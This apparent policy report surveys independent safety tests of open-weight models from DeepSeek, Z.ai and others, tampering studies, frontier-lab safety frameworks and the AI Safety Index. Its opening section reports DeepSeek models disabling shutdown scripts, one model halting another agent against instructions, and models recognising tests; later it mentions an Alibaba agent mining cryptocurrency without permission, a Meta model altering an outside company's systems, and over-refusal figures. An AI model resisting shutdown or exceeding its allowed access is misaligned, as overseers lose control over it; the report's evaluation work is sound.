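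### Shutdown tests of DeepSeek models

Two Chinese groups tested whether DeepSeek's models would let people switch them off. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the August version of V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, but agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It also scored above human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests.

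The model's safeguards were weaker than one might expect from these ability results. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) also found the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro brittle.

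Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller and newer model, V4.1 Flash. The group took no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. It did so in 2% of tests when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

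The 39% and 40% figures are so close partly by luck, since the groups used different models and probably different tests. The agreement is still useful because Fangcun had no contract with DeepSeek. Fangcun's researchers thought the model's focus on finishing a task could override caution. The sharp fall to 2% supports this explanation over a fixed goal of staying switched on, because one extra instruction would be less likely to suppress such a goal.

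Operators can write that instruction themselves, even when they run the weights without a filter, but they should not rely on it alone. In another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped a different agent's program to free memory, although its instructions said not to interfere. A hospital would be safer if it kept the shutdown control on a system the model had no permission to change.

Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested. This makes the exact percentages unreliable, and the error could go either way. A model might behave better because it expects people to be watching, or it might treat the shutdown script as a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

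### Whether CAISI's findings are biased

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so it has an interest in findings that make Chinese models look weak or unsafe. Its results therefore need support from people who don't share that interest.

Z.ai's own results provide some of that support on hacking ability. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, CAISI's joint test with the British gave it 24%, and Z.ai reported 24.4, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* shows. Z.ai had an incentive to report a high score for its own model, yet its score was only three points above CAISI's. Z.ai also gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2, against 32% in the joint test, but this match is weaker evidence because Z.ai may have reused a published score instead of running the model.

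AISI works closely with CAISI and is not a neutral party, but it used its own tasks and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber skills. The findings on weak safeguards come from a wider range of testers, including SaferAI and two Chinese groups. CAISI also published findings that favoured Z.ai. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at release and found that it strongly resisted hijacking.

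The objection is stronger against CAISI's comparison of safeguards. The agency tested the American models as hosted services, with their filters on, and the Chinese models as bare weights. People would normally use the models this way, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the developer's country from the effect of publishing weights. An American open-weight model without filters would have been a fairer comparison for judging Chinese developers.

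RefusalBench, a public ranking of how models respond to biology requests, includes some American open-weight models. The figures are the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | China | open | 0% | 9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | United States | open | 0% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | United States | open | 0% | 18% |
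| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | United States | closed | 4% | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | United States | closed | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | United States | closed | 32% | 100% |

GLM-5 refused at a rate between those of NVIDIA's two models, and Google's closed model refused about as rarely as NVIDIA's larger one. Country of origin therefore explains little of the difference between models. Grok's results show that a model can refuse most dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones, so Z.ai could make its model more cautious without necessarily making it much less useful.

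An older comparison supports the same conclusion. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, DeepSeek's R1 averaged 0.87 and xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). These averages hide most of the differences between models, because all the models scored at least 0.92 on four of the five tests. On the fifth, HarmBench, R1 scored 0.47 and Grok-4 0.40, while GPT-5 scored 0.98.

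CAISI's conclusions about ability are therefore well supported. Its biology result has less support because the questions are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. SaferAI's findings are consistent with that result, but a British or Chinese test on the same questions would be more convincing.

### Safeguards after tampering

Government testers have mostly measured what people can get from these models by prompting them. CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed, and describes its results on refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Academic and non-profit researchers have measured the effect of tampering, though mostly on much smaller models.

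*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully compliant, specific and convincing). It counted a tampered model only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, which excluded models that complied with everything but were too damaged to help.

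Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special protection, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model reached 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before any tampering.

Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of experiments, where Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Meta's Llama-3-70B reached 0.93. Even training on harmless data weakened refusals. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 after such training, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should therefore retest its refusals afterwards.

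Hossain and colleagues also tested models that researchers had hardened against tampering. One method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's score on the knowledge test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18. Another reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack. No defence withstood the full-strength attacks. The study covered only defences based on refusal, so it does not show whether keeping dangerous material out of the training data would work better.

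Compliance is only half of the danger, since a model that knows little can comply with everything and still be of little help. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two by multiplying a model's accuracy *a* on questions related to dangerous knowledge by the rate *c* at which it complies with dangerous requests:

effective dangerous capability = *a* × *c*

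The safety gap is the increase in this number when somebody removes the safeguards. In an invented example, a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%. Both comply with 10% of dangerous requests with the safeguards and 95% without them. The gap is 0.34 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one, because the same refusals blocked access to more knowledge in the large model.

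Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the gap widened as the models got larger. A developer cannot assume that refusals that seem adequate on a small model will be adequate on its flagship.

The measure is only a rough proxy for danger. Each question has four possible answers, so a fully compliant model that guessed at random would score about 0.25. Someone who can pick the right answer about a laboratory method may still be unable to carry it out, and so may someone the model advises.

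The two studies are not fully independent, because researchers from FAR.AI worked on both and Casper is also an author of the TamperBench paper. Their main finding agrees with the UK institute's view that users with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Neither study covers models as capable as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so how much those models could help with biology once their refusals are gone remains an important unknown.

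### Which developers get tested

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have attracted most of the outside testing. In the table, "missing" means the same as in the earlier tables.

| Developer | Models with independent results | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5, GLM-5.2 | CAISI, AISI, SaferAI, RefusalBench |
| DeepSeek | R1, V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | CAISI, AISI, Concordia AI, Fangcun AI, FAR.AI, Stanford |
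| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen-2.5 and Qwen3, up to 72 billion parameters | TamperBench and Safety Gap researchers |
| Mistral | a 7-billion-parameter model | TamperBench researchers |
| MiniMax | at least one model (name missing) | RefusalBench |
| LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom, Naver, Cohere, AI21, TII | missing | missing |

Model capability explains part of this imbalance. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. Testing the strongest models first is a sensible use of limited staff. Political interest in Chinese technology probably plays a part too, at least in the United States.

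The imbalance makes it hard to compare developers. Z.ai's failures are public because several groups looked for them, while the Korean AI Safety Institute has tested 42 models and published few of the results. A buyer could easily mistake the lack of bad news about a Korean or French model for evidence of safety. The Mistral model in TamperBench is also far smaller than Mistral Large 3, so its high harmfulness score is weak evidence about the newer model.

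Testers could fill much of this gap cheaply, because ExploitBench and the TamperBench software are public and LG and Mistral publish weights that anyone can download. The Korean institute could run both benchmarks on the flagship models from the government's sovereign AI programme and publish the scores next to those for GLM-5.2.

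## Comparison with frontier-lab commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more about the safety of their models than DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral does, and they let outsiders test their flagship models before release. But all three frontier labs have weakened earlier promises, including promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

### What the three labs commit to

Each lab has a safety framework. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

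Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, the report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and must explain why their benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it. Anthropic discloses each redaction in the public version and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

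OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare test results with defined levels of danger. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology and hacking but below Critical, the next level up. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the level itself, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI gave versions of GPT-5.5 to Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the American and British institutes before release, and some testers received a version that refused fewer requests. The longest continuous access lasted two to three weeks. OpenAI decides which outside findings go into its system cards, and testers need its approval to publish what they learned before release. OpenAI's own staff were already using the model widely by the time the outside tests finished.

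The labs have made weaker voluntary commitments on incident reporting. OpenAI has internal emergency plans and can roll back a hosted model worldwide, but the institute recommends that it commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, made some of these practices mandatory in January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

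| Practice | The three labs' own commitments | Duty of large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | all three publish one | publish one and follow it |
| System card or similar report | published with major models | summarise the assessment of catastrophic risk and its results |
| Outside testing | all three arrange some | disclose how far outsiders were involved; no duty to involve them |
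| Incident reporting | limited | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Pausing development | conditional or withdrawn | none |

The law sets no maximum level of risk, so a lab can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks.

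SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply to Z.ai, because the company's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the law's revenue threshold and training GLM-5 took about 7% of the compute threshold. Alibaba far exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether the law applies to it depends on training compute.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund call that revision the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are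 blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The current policy commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which means models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It then needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it has one or loses the lead.
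- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause voluntarily whenever it thinks this appropriate.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expects to build. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the rules for highly capable models already apply, including the rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports.

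The other labs have also retreated from their commitments. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour, and the Future of Life Institute considers Google DeepMind's earlier pause commitments effectively void. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to keep developing models, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more. DeepSeek's release policy has a similar weakness, since it assigns risk tiers by comparing a model with its rivals.

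### Scores in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers used fixed standards to grade the areas they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
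|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **0.33** |

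OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.

The four lower-scoring developers failed risk assessment because the institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations of their flagship models, no rewards for outsiders who report safety flaws, and no outside testing before release. Z.ai confirmed in the institute's survey that it had commissioned no such testing. Z.ai had published a CyberGym score of 43.2% for GLM-5, but the institute did not regard this as part of a risk assessment.

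Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek did better on current harms, which depends partly on public benchmarks, but Mistral failed there too. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max scored 0.98 on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, the best of the eight models with results. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came first, with 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. But GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46, the lowest of the eight, on a test of whether a model stays helpful as well as harmless, so it may also refuse some harmless requests. Mistral Large 3 came last on both main benchmarks, with 0.67 and 0.40.

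Mistral's HELM average depends heavily on its score of 0.14 on one test of social bias. Google's model scored 0.00 on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 apparently excludes that result, since it matches the average of the other four. Excluding the bias test from Mistral's average too would raise it to about 0.81, though Mistral would still be last on AIR-Bench.

The reviewers also considered security and privacy failures. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. A Chinese government body found that Z.ai's chatbot collected more personal information than users had authorised. Hackers stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories.

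None of the four had published a safety framework by the cut-off date. Z.ai and Alibaba received slightly higher grades in this area partly because they have dedicated safety teams. In governance, none had published a whistleblower protection policy. In information sharing, none disclosed its chatbot's standing instructions or a specification of how its models should behave. All four failed existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but even Anthropic and OpenAI received only a D+.

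### How far to trust the scores

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 in August or the guidelines Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. It also does not cover Mistral's Shieldstral filter, Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or DeepSeek's December release policy. Among the frontier labs, it leaves out Anthropic's current policy and its November announcement.

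DeepSeek would probably gain the most from an update. If its new policy earned a C- for safety frameworks, the grade Meta received, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by at most 0.28, to 0.75, which is still below Z.ai's and Alibaba's.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If all ten counted equally, moving from the worst to the best result on that indicator would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score. The indirect effect could be larger, because a company that answers can describe practices that outsiders don't know about. Google DeepMind and Meta, for instance, used the survey to share details of their whistleblowing policies. Yet Z.ai's score is almost identical to Alibaba's, even though only Z.ai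 answered.

The appendix also lists survey answers about emergency drills and model rollbacks under Alibaba's name, although Alibaba didn't respond to the survey. This is probably an error, and the answers may belong to Z.ai, which the institute praises elsewhere for its incident preparations. If reviewers relied on that page, Alibaba may have received credit for another company's work.

The choice of indicators both helps and hurts open-weight developers. One indicator counts against DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral for releasing their best models without protection against tampering. Another favours developers that let customers run their best models privately. No separate indicator covers testing after hostile fine-tuning, which is among the most useful safety practices for an open-weight developer. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the total score, which hurts a company like Mistral, whose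 leaders consider existential risks exaggerated.

These problems could change the order of the four lowest-scoring companies, but they are too small to explain why Anthropic scored about three times as high as Z.ai.

### Practices by developer

The index covers only three of the twelve mid-size developers surveyed, plus Alibaba. The table adds the others and separates promises from actions. "Missing" means the same as in the earlier tables.

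| Developer | Promised | Done | Published | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | regular Risk Reports; delay in two situations | biology, hacking and AI-research tests | system cards; redacted Risk Reports | UK AISI before release; METR reviewed part of a Risk Report |
| OpenAI | safety framework, though leaders can override safety advisers | the same kinds of test; hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss | system cards; gpt-oss test methods | five groups before GPT-5.5's release |
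| Google DeepMind | safety framework | the same kinds of test, plus manipulation | model cards; framework reports | three firms before release |
| Z.ai | Seoul commitments | safety tests and a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 | hacking scores; no safety results | security partners before GLM-5.3's weights came out; several groups after earlier releases |
| DeepSeek | release policy | safety tests of R1 | R1 results; no safety section for V4 | several groups after release |
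| Moonshot AI | missing | ten days between Kimi K3's launch and its weights | missing | AISI and CAISI before the weights came out |
| MiniMax | Seoul commitments | restricted the public version of M4 | account of M4's behaviour in testing | RefusalBench |
| Mistral | Seoul commitments; EU Code of Practice | built a filter | the filter's test results | public benchmarks; tampering tests of a small model |
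| Alibaba (Qwen) | missing | missing | account of an agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission | public benchmarks; tampering tests of older models |
| LG AI Research | missing | refusal training and tests | two refusal scores | missing |
| SK Telecom | missing | in-house red-teaming | attack success rates | public contest |
| Upstage | missing | blind comparison of conversations | its results | public contest |
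| Naver | safety framework; tests every three months | in-house red-teaming | missing | public contest |
| Cohere | safety framework; Seoul commitments; EU Code of Practice | missing | missing | public contest |
| AI21 | missing | risk evaluation before release | its results | missing |
| TII | Seoul commitments | missing | missing | missing |

A developer's safety commitments are a poor guide to its other practices in the table. AI21 published a risk evaluation with its model although it had not signed the Seoul commitments, while the table lists no comparable results for Cohere or TII, which had signed them.

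### Why the gap exists

Money is the most obvious explanation. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November share sale. That is about 175 times what Z.ai spent on research and development in 2025. A lab with that much money can hire biologists and run tests for weeks, which helps explain why its evaluations go deeper.

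A lack of money doesn't explain why cheap safety measures are absent. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all five questions in its biology challenge, and a whistleblowing policy costs little more than legal fees. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but scored no higher, and well-funded xAI scored 0.65, below both.

Reliance on regulators fits the Chinese companies better. The institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba with labelling AI-generated text and images, which Chinese law requires, but found no such labels from Mistral. On dangerous capabilities, where no binding national rule exists, the same Chinese companies had published almost nothing. A draft standard in Shanghai lists self-replication and help with biological weapons among the risks of large models, but would require capability tests only for cyberattacks. The institute suggests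 that Chinese companies make few voluntary promises partly because they expect the state to set the rules. One of its reviewers criticised this as "complete passivity".

Disagreement about the risks probably explains part of Mistral's record, since its chief executive has dismissed warnings about extreme risks as a distraction. It explains much less of Z.ai's record, since that company helped write strict guidelines on testing open-weight models. Anthropic's retreat shows that taking the risks seriously does not guarantee firm commitments either.

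Weak incentives explain the widest range of cases. Chae and colleagues' download figures suggest that careful documentation wins developers few users. If a criminal misuses downloaded weights, the victims suffer most of the harm, rather than the developer. Frontier labs respond to incentives too. They relaxed their promises as competition increased and expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But legal pressure alone can produce a poor document. The institute's reviewers found that xAI's published framework names nobody with clear authority to stop a release.

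These explanations overlap, and no study has separated them. A cheap requirement to publish test results would help distinguish between them. If documentation then improved quickly, a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

### The case for open weights as a check

Supporters of open weights can argue that a developer's promises matter less if anybody can test its model. CAISI and Fangcun AI, for example, didn't need the developers' cooperation to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Researchers can also alter the weights, repeat each other's experiments and keep studying a version after its developer has moved on to a newer one.

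Outsiders studying a closed model depend on the company for information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers must take part of the conclusion on trust. The Future of Life Institute found no independent review of the safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models it examined.

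But METR also saw information that can't be learned from a model's weights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. That judgement depended on internal information about how AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, which the weights can't reveal.

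Outsiders can therefore learn more about a model from open weights than from privileged access, but less about the company. Scrutiny of open weights also comes too late to stop a release and depends on somebody choosing to test the model. Few testers have published results on LG's models. A developer could get most of the benefits of both approaches by giving outside testers the weights and its internal test results several weeks before publishing the model.

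### US government review

The American government has begun reviewing some models before release, but little is public about how it does so. The programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Participation is formally voluntary, though MacCarthy argues that the threat of export controls pressures companies to cooperate. In June the Commerce Department used such controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, which worked because Anthropic hosts the model.

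MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models, and thinks they won more than they needed. Muse Spark 1.2 could be exempt from the review because Meta plans to publish its weights, even though its closed predecessor accessed and altered an outside company's systems during a security test.

Defenders of the exemption often argue that reviewing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training a copy on their outputs. This reply understates the difference between open and closed models, because a lab can monitor or withdraw its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI has begun to do by winding its service down, but a developer cannot withdraw published weights.

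A stronger reply is that reviewers can test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, and notes that it could order American cloud companies and Hugging Face to stop offering them. A ban would keep most ordinary businesses from using a dangerous model, but it would not stop an attacker who already had a copy.

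Although the review exempts open models, the US government's CAISI has tested GLM-5.2 and, before its weights were released, Kimi K3. Extending the review to open models would make pre-release tests routine, and a bad result could keep the weights from becoming public only if it came before release.
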